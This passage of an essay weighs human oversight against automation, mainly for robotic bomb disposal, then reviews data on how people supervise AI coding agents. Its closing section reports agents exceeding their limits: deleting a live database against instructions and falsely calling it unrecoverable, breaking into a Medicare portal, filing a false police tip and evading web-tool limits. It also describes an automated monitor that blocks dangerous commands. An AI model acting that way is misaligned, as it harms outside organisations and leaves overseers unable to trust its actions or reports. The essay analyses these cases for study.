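Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. An expert bomb technician working with mediocre software would be like the bird classifiers, and approval could work well. The technician's approval would become less useful as the software improved.

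Newer AI has not changed the overall result. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier sample. By late October 2026 the agents had covered 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is only a correlation. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

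Both analyses measure average performance, but an approval step is often meant to prevent a rare disaster. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy by rejecting good proposals might still stop a proposal that would kill somebody. The baseline is also demanding, because an organisation may not know beforehand whether the person or the AI is better at the job.

### Whether skill fades

Evidence for the last step in Bainbridge's argument, the loss of practice, comes mainly from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

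*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

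This observational study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed to the fall. The centres' workload nearly doubled, to 1,382 colonoscopies including those with AI, after Poland suspended its national screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each search took. The fall remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, though Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thought the patients probably still differed in other ways. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against blaming AI alone.

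*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. The Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment, their last rate was not significantly different from their first. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect in that group.

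Both results may be right. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone, which would mean the Polish doctors had become less attentive, not less skilled. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced, though ordinary learning over those years could have hidden a loss.

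None of these studies tests the strongest form of Bainbridge's claim. The doctors still steered the instrument and examined the bowel themselves with the AI on, so they practised every working day. An EOD technician who spent years only approving a robot's actions would get far less practice.

### Oversight required by rule

Many governments nonetheless require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and found two faults. First, experiments on automation bias suggest that people can't provide the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and both agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to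 show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan.

An approval step that catches a third of errors is better than none if it takes little time and effort and the reviewer rarely rejects good proposals. Green's objection is strongest when the approval step is used to justify allowing a system that would otherwise be too dangerous. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) adds that automated systems now decide in milliseconds, while Petrov had minutes to doubt the Soviet missile warning.

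Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, goes further in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He argues that a last-minute human override is least dependable in a crisis, when people most want one, because the person has little time, is under stress, and has no more information than the system does. The article does not represent the academy's official position.

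Santoro gives the example of soldiers who have heard of a threat involving a white van and then see one. If cues such as the van's timing and movement are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers could in principle build them into a model. If the situation is too new for the model, Santoro sees no reason to expect a soldier under pressure to do better. In Santoro's view, commanders should decide beforehand how many missed threats to accept in order to spare civilians. People would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing each decision.

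The argument is convincing where a person has only seconds to act and no independent source of information, as was more or less true of the Patriot crews in Iraq. But people who watch for general signs of failure face the vigilance problem too, although Santoro would give them software to help. More importantly, a person in a new situation can sometimes find out more. A bomb disposal team usually has time to move the camera, take an X-ray or leave the device alone for an hour, so Santoro's argument doesn't fit the render-safe step well.

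### When approval works

Defenders of approval can reply that most of these experiments tested reviewers under conditions that made failure likely. A reviewer with enough time, independent information, few cases and real power to refuse might do much better.

Whether the reviewer has independent information probably matters most. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking a transcript can compare it with the recording or with their own memory of the conversation. Biro's doctors had to judge a fluent draft, and nothing in it showed what was missing.

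Extra reviewers add little if they all rely on the same information. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described checking less when they were in a hurry or thought little was at stake. The software engineer Uwe Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, describes agents' plans that run to hundreds of lines, with the one serious mistake hidden in the middle. Designers can reduce the reviewing work by choosing systems that need less checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems that were almost equally accurate when working alone. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but only 29.6% of the other's.

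A reviewer also needs to be able to refuse without penalty. Pilots can abandon an automatic landing with few consequences, but a clerk with an hourly quota loses pay or standing with every case that takes longer, and will soon learn to press "approve".

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that organisations test whether approval is working by planting known errors and counting how many reviewers catch. It also suggests watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same, moving people regularly between assisted and unassisted work, and choosing reviewers who know the subject. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors avoid this loss of trust only if reviewers learn afterwards which errors were tests.

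Bomb disposal meets these conditions better than most office work does. A team deals with one device at a time, has several ways to inspect it, and can nearly always reject a proposed step. An expert technician who approves each step might therefore catch errors quite reliably, and the medical experiments should not count heavily against this.

### What carrying out the action adds

Having a person carry out a task adds safety only if doing it makes them better informed or more attentive than approving it would. An operator who uses a robot with touch feedback to pull a wire can feel it resist and stop halfway, while someone who approved the same movement after watching an animation of it would not feel that resistance. Choosing each step may also keep attention on the object, though Bainbridge pointed out that people at the controls notice only what the task makes them look at. They may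 miss changes elsewhere as easily as someone who is only monitoring.

If a person simply does what the software dictates, carrying out the action themselves is just a slower way of approving it. Bainbridge saw no point in having a computer instruct a person who mechanically passes on its commands, since a machine could do that more reliably. Steering can also distract people from judging what to do, which may be why operators in the study by Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues had fewer collisions when they approved actions instead of steering.

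Where manual work does provide better information, people have to stay good at it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them a simulator. Simulators can't include faults that nobody has thought of, which matters for improvised bombs, so training has to teach general strategies.

Either kind of practice takes time. Hands-on practice also means giving people work that the machine could do faster or better. An organisation that automates all the routine jobs and leaves only the rare, dangerous ones to a person will save that time, but the person will have had little practice when one of the hardest jobs comes up.

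## When keeping manual control is rational

Keeping a person at the controls costs time, attention and practice. That cost is worth paying if the person is sufficiently less likely than the machine to make a serious mistake that nobody can put right. In symbols, manual control is the better choice when

(p_m − p_h) × L > c

Here p_m is the chance that the machine makes an error and nobody recovers from it in time, and p_h is the same chance for a person. L is the loss from such an error, and c is the extra cost of having the person do the work, both in the same unit, such as dollars. The left-hand side is the average loss that manual control prevents per job.

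If the machine is at least as reliable as the person, the left-hand side is zero or negative, however large L is. High stakes alone therefore don't justify manual control. They make any difference in reliability matter more, whether it favors the person or the machine.

In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a similar criterion for choosing between a person and a machine to detect failures. Either can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, so the criterion uses each one's rates of both errors, how serious each kind of error is, and how often real failures happen. The simpler formula above is enough for a task that somebody has already decided to do, such as disabling a bomb.

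### Errors that someone can reverse

An error causes the loss only if nobody reverses it in time. If e is the chance of making an error and r is the chance of reversing it, the chance of an unrecovered error is

p = e × (1 − r)

The numbers in this example are invented. An expert makes an error in 1 of every 1,000 render-safe procedures, and software makes an error in 1 of every 200. An explosion would do $5 million of damage to an evacuated building. Having the expert steer the robot costs $2,000 more than using the software, mainly because the road stays closed longer. Nobody can reverse an explosion, so r is zero. Manual control then prevents an average loss of (0.005 − 0.001) × $5 million, or $20,000, which is ten times its extra cost.

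Now suppose the same robot is driving to the device, with the same error rates and possible loss, but someone can reverse 99% of the errors by stopping and backing up. Manual control now prevents an average loss of only $200, a tenth of its cost. The squad should let the software drive and have the expert take over for the render-safe step, which is roughly what American bomb squad commanders asked for in 2013.

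Irreversibility alone doesn't justify manual control either. If the device were in an empty field, an explosion might destroy only a $200,000 robot. Manual control would then prevent an average loss of $800 but still cost $2,000, so the software should do even the render-safe step.

### Deadlines that a person cannot meet

A person who is too slow may be no use at all. If q is the chance that the person can act before the deadline, and doing nothing causes the full loss, then

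p_h = (1 − q) + q × e_h × (1 − r_h)

where e_h and r_h are the person's own chances of making an error and having it reversed. When q is 90%, even an expert who never makes a mistake fails in one case out of ten, and software that fails once in 200 is much safer. This is why Auto-GCAS doesn't wait for a pilot's permission.

Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a fuller model of this kind for an airliner that loses an engine during its takeoff run. The pilots should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, V1, and take off if it has reached V1. They have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin stopping the aircraft. The model includes false alerts and pilots who hesitate. Inagaki concludes that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and that the computer should have it close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate.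 Between those speeds, who should have authority depends on the situation.

The best choice can therefore change within seconds during a task. Inagaki and colleagues also considered a display that tells pilots to go or abort, so that they don't have to work out what "engine failure" means at their current speed. In experiments, passing authority between pilot and computer made decisions more accurate than better displays alone did.

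Asking for permission also takes time. Inagaki reports a computer simulation of an emergency procedure for a leak in a nuclear power plant. The procedure finished soonest when the computer acted unless an operator vetoed the step within a set time, and later when the computer waited for approval. Letting operators decide when to switch on the automation is also risky, because tired people in one experiment were less likely to use it when they should have.

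Most render-safe procedures leave enough time for q to be close to 1. The choice then depends mainly on the error rates, which are hard to measure.

### What 200 successful trials show

Suppose software disables 200 test devices in a row under conditions like those it will face in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 200 straight successes is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, which is therefore the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate.

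The usual shortcut is 3/n, where n is the number of trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. They advised using it when n is above 30.

If an expert fails once in 1,000 tasks, showing by this standard that software fails no more often takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 4,700. The US Navy team that made 328 IEDs safe between April and October 2005 would have needed four to five years to deal with 3,000, even at that wartime pace.

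The standard is also harder to meet than it looks. A squad that requires 3,000 trials without a failure would reject software exactly as good as its own experts about 95% of the time, and software that fails once in 10,000 tasks about a quarter of the time.

The expert's record needs the same scrutiny. Even if none of the Navy team's 328 procedures had gone wrong, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 0.9%, so nobody could have inferred a rate as low as 1 in 1,000 from that team alone. Records from many teams might support such a figure, but only if they include the operators who died.

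### Why expected loss uses the average

The 1.5% bound is a cautious upper figure, but the decision formula needs an average. Calculating one requires a prior, a description of how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the trials. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Updating this prior on n trials without a failure gives an average rate of 1/(n + 2). For 200 trials that is 1/202, or about 0.5%, which is the figure used for the software in the bomb squad example.

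The average is the right figure because the loss from an explosion doesn't depend on the software's failure rate, so averaging p × L over the possible rates gives the same answer as multiplying the average p by L. If the squad used the 1.5% bound instead, it would calculate that manual control prevents a loss of $70,000 per job, when the expected figure is $20,000. If manual control cost $40,000, the squad would choose it and pay twice what the protection was worth.

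Using the upper bound can also make people less careful, because a figure meant to be cautious can make a danger look smaller. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss Smith's newborn daughter, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare genetic disorders after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the upper bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the average gave 5.3%.

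The average depends heavily on the prior when there have been no failures. Another common prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, would halve the software's expected failure rate to 0.25%. The uniform prior isn't very realistic either, since it implies a 50% chance that the software fails more than half the time.

Winkler and colleagues prefer a prior based on what people already know. In their example, a dye used in medical imaging causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new dye has caused none in its first 167. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye's reaction rate. With a prior centred on the old dye's record, they get an expected rate of 0.022%, about 80 times lower. The first program to disable improvised bombs would have no predecessor with a known record, so experts would probably disagree about its prior.

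A squad that plans to use the software many times needs to know the whole distribution as well as the average. After 200 perfect trials and with a uniform prior, the chance of at least one failure in the next 200 uses is about 50%, even though the expected failure rate is 0.5% per use. An organisation that could not survive one failure should know this risk before starting, and may then choose more protection than the average loss justifies. It would be clearer to include that extra caution in L, or in an explicit safety requirement, than to exaggerate the failure rate.

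### Opponents who change the devices

All these calculations assume that the next device resembles the ones in the trials. Bomb makers can undermine that assumption on purpose. Let w be the chance that the next device is of a kind the trials didn't cover, and let p_new be the software's failure rate on such devices. Its overall failure rate is then

p_m = (1 − w) × p_old + w × p_new

If p_old is 0.5%, w is 5% and p_new is 20%, the overall rate is about 1.5%, three times the rate on familiar devices. Further trials with the old devices can't bring it below 1%, because the new designs alone contribute one percentage point. The software could pass 3,000 or 30,000 such trials and still be ten times as likely to fail as the expert in the example.

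The value of w may also rise after a squad starts using the software, because bomb makers study how squads work. If every squad used the same program, one bomb design that defeated it could work against all of them.

Software developers can respond quickly to new threats, as Dstl showed by retraining its recognition models on them. But retraining partly changes the software, so developers have to show that its earlier successes are still evidence of how well it works. They could do this by testing it on some recent devices kept out of its training data.

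People also do worse with unfamiliar devices. If the expert failed on 1% of new designs, their overall failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 0.15%, and manual control would still be much safer than the software. But if insurgents designed the device to exploit a habit of human operators, the expert might do no better than the software. Without a trial comparing the two, the case for manual control here depends on a plausible assumption about p_new.

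### Refusing distance and refusing autonomy

The bomb squad example included only damage to property because the operator was already behind the cordon. Suppose instead that the team works by hand, one device in 1,000 explodes during the work, and an explosion kills whoever is beside it. The team would lose an average of one operator for every 1,000 devices. With a remote-controlled robot, it would lose almost none. Making the robot autonomous could then save hardly any more operators, and it would cause more explosions if the software made more mistakes than the operator.

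An operator who refuses to use a robot at all may be risking a life for the sake of a habit, but insisting on steering the robot by hand gives up very little safety. Software that steers the robot therefore has to offer some other benefit, such as fewer errors or faster work.

This reasoning works only if the operator is out of danger. According to the University of Maryland, ordinary radio links have kept PackBot operators within hundreds of feet of the robot, where an explosion can still hurt them. University staff and US Navy engineers tested a longer link, using a drone more than a mile overhead to relay the signal, which let operators work from farther away without giving up any control.

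The case for autonomy is stronger when a robot loses its link to the operator. *Control of a small robot using a hybrid optical modulating retro-reflector/RF link* (2014) notes that both enemy and friendly forces may jam the signal. It describes an optical link that avoids jamming but needs a clear line of sight. A cable also avoids jamming, but soldiers in Afghanistan and Iraq found that robots ran over their fibre-optic cables or snagged them on corners.

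In *Maintaining Communication Link for a Robot Operating in a Hazardous Environment*, Nguyen, Pezeshkian and colleagues (2004) considered letting the robot avoid obstacles and plan short routes by itself. It would then have needed to exchange less data and could have used radio frequencies that pass through walls more easily. But the team had found that soldiers on critical missions wanted complete control of the robot to minimise surprises.

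The soldiers' preference had ruled out one use of autonomy, so the engineers automated the radio link instead, which helped the operator keep control. Small relay robots followed the main robot and stopped by themselves wherever the signal was about to become too weak. In one test, an operator drove the main robot through an underground bunker from one side of a hill to the other, using live video that the relay robots passed back. A high iron threshold stopped one relay robot, but the main robot still got through.

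Having many devices can also make manual control the more dangerous choice. Suppose there are ten bombs in places that people can't leave, and one expert who needs an hour for each. The bombs would spend a total of 45 hours waiting for the expert. If a waiting bomb has a 0.5% chance of exploding each hour, the delay alone would cause an average of 0.225 explosions. Ten robots working at once, each with a 0.5% failure rate, would cause an average of 0.05. The slower, more careful method would therefore lead to over four times as many explosions on average, though a flaw shared by all ten robots could cause several at once.

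Urgent threats are the remaining exception. A device with a running timer in a hospital that nobody can evacuate may leave no time for careful manual work. Aegis, a defence system on US Navy warships, lets the crew choose a mode that suits the threat. Inagaki describes three modes: manual, automatic except that a person presses the fire button, and fully automatic for attacks that leave too little time to react.

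### Features that favour manual control

The table lists seven features that favour manual control and how each one affects the calculation.

| Feature | Effect on the calculation | Does the render-safe step have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible errors | r is close to zero | Yes, if the error sets off the device |
| No warning before failure | A person can't take over in time, so r stays low | Often |
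| Novel or adversarial cases | w and p_new raise p_m | Yes for improvised bombs, less so for factory-made munitions |
| Thin track record | The expected p_m stays high | Yes, judging by public evidence |
| Cues the machine lacks | p_h is lower than p_m | Sometimes |
| Enough time | q is close to 1 | Usually |
| Low volume | Savings may never repay the cost of testing | Usually, outside wartime |

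A task could have six of these features and still be suitable for automation if the machine were clearly more reliable than a person, so the number of features alone doesn't determine whether to keep manual control.

Automation is easier to justify for tasks that are done often. Suppose software became as reliable as the expert and saved the $2,000 per device that manual control costs. If the software cost $20 million to develop and test, squads would have to use it on 10,000 devices to recover the money. A police force that handles a few suspicious packages a month has little reason to fund that, though armed forces clearing a battlefield might.

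A person can safely leave a machine alone if it reliably stops and alerts someone before it fails. The aerospace researcher Amy Pritchett argues in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* that most autonomous systems can't detect when they are reaching their limits. Someone supervising such a system has to keep watching it and step in fast enough, which people do badly.

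The drug-laboratory robot that Dutch police tested partly solves this problem. Meijer and colleagues explain that it requests remote control when it detects a person or a chemical container. The operator can also choose between giving the robot full autonomy, picking its destination, picking a specific action such as opening a door, and steering it directly. But the robot only requests help in situations that its developers listed beforehand, and it won't do so for a container it fails to recognise.

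A person may also notice cues that the software doesn't use, but this advantage can be temporary. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that babies were developing dangerous infections before blood tests confirmed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about specific cases and identified the signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature, then used those signs to train new nurses. Engineers might identify bomb technicians' cues in the same way and build them into the software, adding any sensors it needed.

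### When expert intuition deserves trust

That study of nurses appears in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), a paper by two psychologists who expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied how fire commanders and other experts make good decisions quickly. They agreed that intuition deserves trust only when two conditions are met. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what is happening or what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

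Confidence isn't a substitute for either condition. People feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is sparse and unreliable. Feedback can also mislead them. Kahneman and Klein cite an early twentieth-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and so spread the disease he was predicting.

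Bomb disposal meets the two conditions unevenly. Factory-made munitions of the same type are alike, so their markings and shape are usually reliable cues, but the maker of an improvised bomb may add misleading ones. Operators can get immediate feedback by practising on replicas, and the parts they recover from a real device can show whether they diagnosed it correctly. But an operator who misdiagnoses a bomb and happens to choose an action that works may learn the wrong lesson, especially if the action destroys the evidence. Some operators also get little real practice, like the Air Force technician who had one recorded call-out in two years.

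Someone can therefore be an expert on landmines and have poor intuitions about a new kind of improvised bomb. Kahneman and Klein think most professions have such gaps. They add that people who use standard methods, get clear feedback and suffer directly from their errors seem to know the limits of their expertise better than others. EOD teams fit that description well, since their members defer to one another's specialities.

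Intuition isn't the best argument for human control of unfamiliar devices, because nobody has had a chance to learn the right cues. Experts may still be good at noticing that a device is unfamiliar. They can then investigate instead of relying on intuition, if they have time.

Simple algorithms have often done as well as experts or better. In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in medicine and psychology, statistical methods were more accurate than experts in about half, and experts were more accurate in only eight. The two were roughly equal in the rest. Kahneman and Klein explain that algorithms have an advantage when cues are weak, because they use those cues consistently, and in highly predictable settings, where people make mistakes when their attention lapses.

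Kahneman and Klein also list requirements for replacing expert judgement with an algorithm. Its developers must know which variables matter and be able to measure success. They also need a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and conditions that are unlikely to change. For improvised bombs, they often lack similar cases and stable conditions. Common factory-made munitions come much closer to meeting the requirements, so they would be a more sensible place to start automating the render-safe step.

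### Responsibility

Some people would want a human operator even if the machine were equally reliable, because they think a person should answer for an action that could kill. This moral reason is separate from the calculation, and including it in p_h or L would present a judgement about responsibility as a measurement of danger.

Pritchett says that people can give work to an autonomous system but can't delegate "responsibility for the safe outcome". Someone can be responsible for an action without carrying it out. A commander can take responsibility for choosing well-tested software, just as a hospital can take responsibility for the equipment it buys. But it seems unfair to blame an operator for an error they had no realistic chance of preventing.

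An organisation can avoid that unfairness by giving the operator real control, or by holding the people who chose and built the software responsible. Manual control is the simpler solution when the operator and the software are about equally safe, but it becomes harder to defend as the software improves. If an expert caused one fatal explosion in 1,000 procedures and the software caused one in 10,000, keeping the expert in control would result in nine more fatal explosions in every 10,000 procedures. The people at risk might reasonably care more about preventing those deaths than about whether a person was in control.

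Inagaki rejects the universal rule, held by many engineers, that a person must always have final authority over automation, and argues that only calculations, simulations and experiments can settle who should have authority. That seems right for safety questions, but an experiment can't determine how much extra danger a society should accept to keep a person responsible.

### A test for aversion

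Parasuraman and Riley call relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". One can distinguish disuse from sound judgement by checking whether a preference for manual control varies with the task, responds to evidence and matches actual performance.

Most of the operators in the interviews and trials accepted automation for some tasks, whereas someone who simply disliked it would probably refuse it for nearly all of them. The soldiers in Idaho steered by hand while inspecting suspicious objects and let the robot drive itself home. The soldiers Nguyen and colleagues worked with came closer to aversion, since they wanted control of everything on critical missions. A preference that varies by task isn't necessarily sensible, though, because people may keep the tasks they enjoy and hand over the boring ones.

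The two operators who had to watch search robots without intervening changed their minds in response to evidence. Being unable to step in affected them emotionally, but over time they began to think the robots might not need their help. Robinson and colleagues describe this as a possible shift from "operator as necessary" to "operator as optional". One operator said they would believe more in a robot's abilities if they knew it could sense a dangerous area and stay out of it. People aren't showing aversion if they say what evidence would change their minds and then change them when they see it.

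Actual performance is the hardest part of the test to check. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, some people rejected a forecasting model after seeing it do better than a person, and they clearly failed this part. No one has published a fair comparison for the render-safe step, so we can't yet say whether bomb disposal operators pass. Kahneman and Klein observe that experts resist formal methods "for both good and bad reasons", and the same operator may have both kinds.

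A fair test would have operators say beforehand what evidence would persuade them to hand over the render-safe step for a particular kind of device. Software as good as an expert should have a realistic chance of meeting the requirement, which rules out demanding 3,000 trials without a failure. Independent testers would then run the trials, including some on devices new to both the software and the operators. If the software met the requirement and the operators still refused to use it, with no new reason, aversion would be the best explanation. The same test should apply to commanders and manufacturers who want to automate the step regardless of the results.

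## What the record of AI agents shows

Unlike bomb disposal operators, many people who use AI agents give up control as they gain experience. They begin by approving each action and later let the agent act without asking. The most detailed public data on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic can see how people use its agents, but it also earns more when they use them more.

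### How much people delegate

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026, some of it from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software for its user. At that time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

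Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn lasts until Claude stops working or the user interrupts it.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more guidance.

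The "experienced" users had used the product for no more than about five months, because the figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. People who disliked it had probably left long before their 750th session, and those who stayed may have been more trusting from the start.

The other part of the study covers 998,481 individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on Claude. About 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

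Claude itself classified these actions from the context around each one. That context didn't show whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether somebody reviewed the result later. When Anthropic checked a sample, Claude had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably below 73%.

The 0.8% figure also understates how many tasks include an irreversible action, because one task can take many actions. If every task took 100 actions and each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of tasks would include at least one. The real share is probably lower, since irreversible actions are likely to cluster in kinds of work such as customer service.

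The study leaves out everyone who uses agents from OpenAI, Google or any other developer. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The figures are therefore a poor guide to agents in hospitals, banks or government offices.

### Whether people read permission requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most requests are probably for harmless commands. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off. About half of command-line users had also written rules approving some commands in advance, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

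Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes part of the problem to approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. They may reject plans because they prefer another design, not because they see a danger, but the figure suggests that they read proposals when they have a real choice.

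To test how often people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers didn't know which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, a lower rate than that of the doctors who caught a quarter to a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages.

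Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a second AI program checks each action and is meant to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have blocked 943 (89.6%).

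These results probably exaggerate how careless people are. The testers worked in an artificial environment, so a mistake could not destroy anything they cared about. The comparison also leaves out how often auto mode blocked harmless commands, and Anthropic had designed auto mode for this kind of test. But the gap is too large for these problems to explain easily.

The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of work, and an AI model judged the harm. The sample also included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

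Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other apps. Later usage figures will be weaker evidence of what people choose, because many users will have kept the default.

### Four incidents

In July 2025 the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. According to Lemkin's online posts, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to make no changes without permission. It also wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. Lemkin restored the data with Replit's rollback tool, and Replit began keeping customers' test databases separate from their live ones.

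The Medicare breach of June 2026 affected an organisation that had no connection with the agent. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had given an internal model it was training the task of researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts that the agent first failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or passwords, or had deleted anything.

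OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not tell the agency that runs the portal until 10 September. It wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for how it had responded in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Xinhua reported in *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) that the model had lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

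In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, obtained restricted data and got around limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September,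 according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and on 7 October told the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic had already reported four more serious incidents, in which Claude gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the model did). The search missed a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found that batch in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator.

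| Incident | Harm | Time until the user or developer found it | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | Temporary loss of business records | Short, since Lemkin was using the agent | Lemkin restored the data |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal, June 2026 | An outsider obtained non-public data | Up to 54 days | The agency investigated and strengthened the portal's security |
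| Claude sends a false police tip, July 2026 | False information in police records | 72 days | The tip never reached investigators |
| Claude enters an outside system during a test, January 2026 | Unauthorised access | About seven months | Anthropic notified those affected |

In the Medicare and Philadelphia cases, the website owners did not notice what had happened until the developer told them. Developers found most of these incidents by searching their own records, so the public list depends on who searches and what they disclose. An organisation that keeps poor records of its agents' actions would find few incidents to report.

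The last three incidents in the table also happened in automated training or testing, apparently without a person approving each step. They show what agents can do unsupervised, but they aren't evidence that approval failed.

### Where agents resemble bomb disposal

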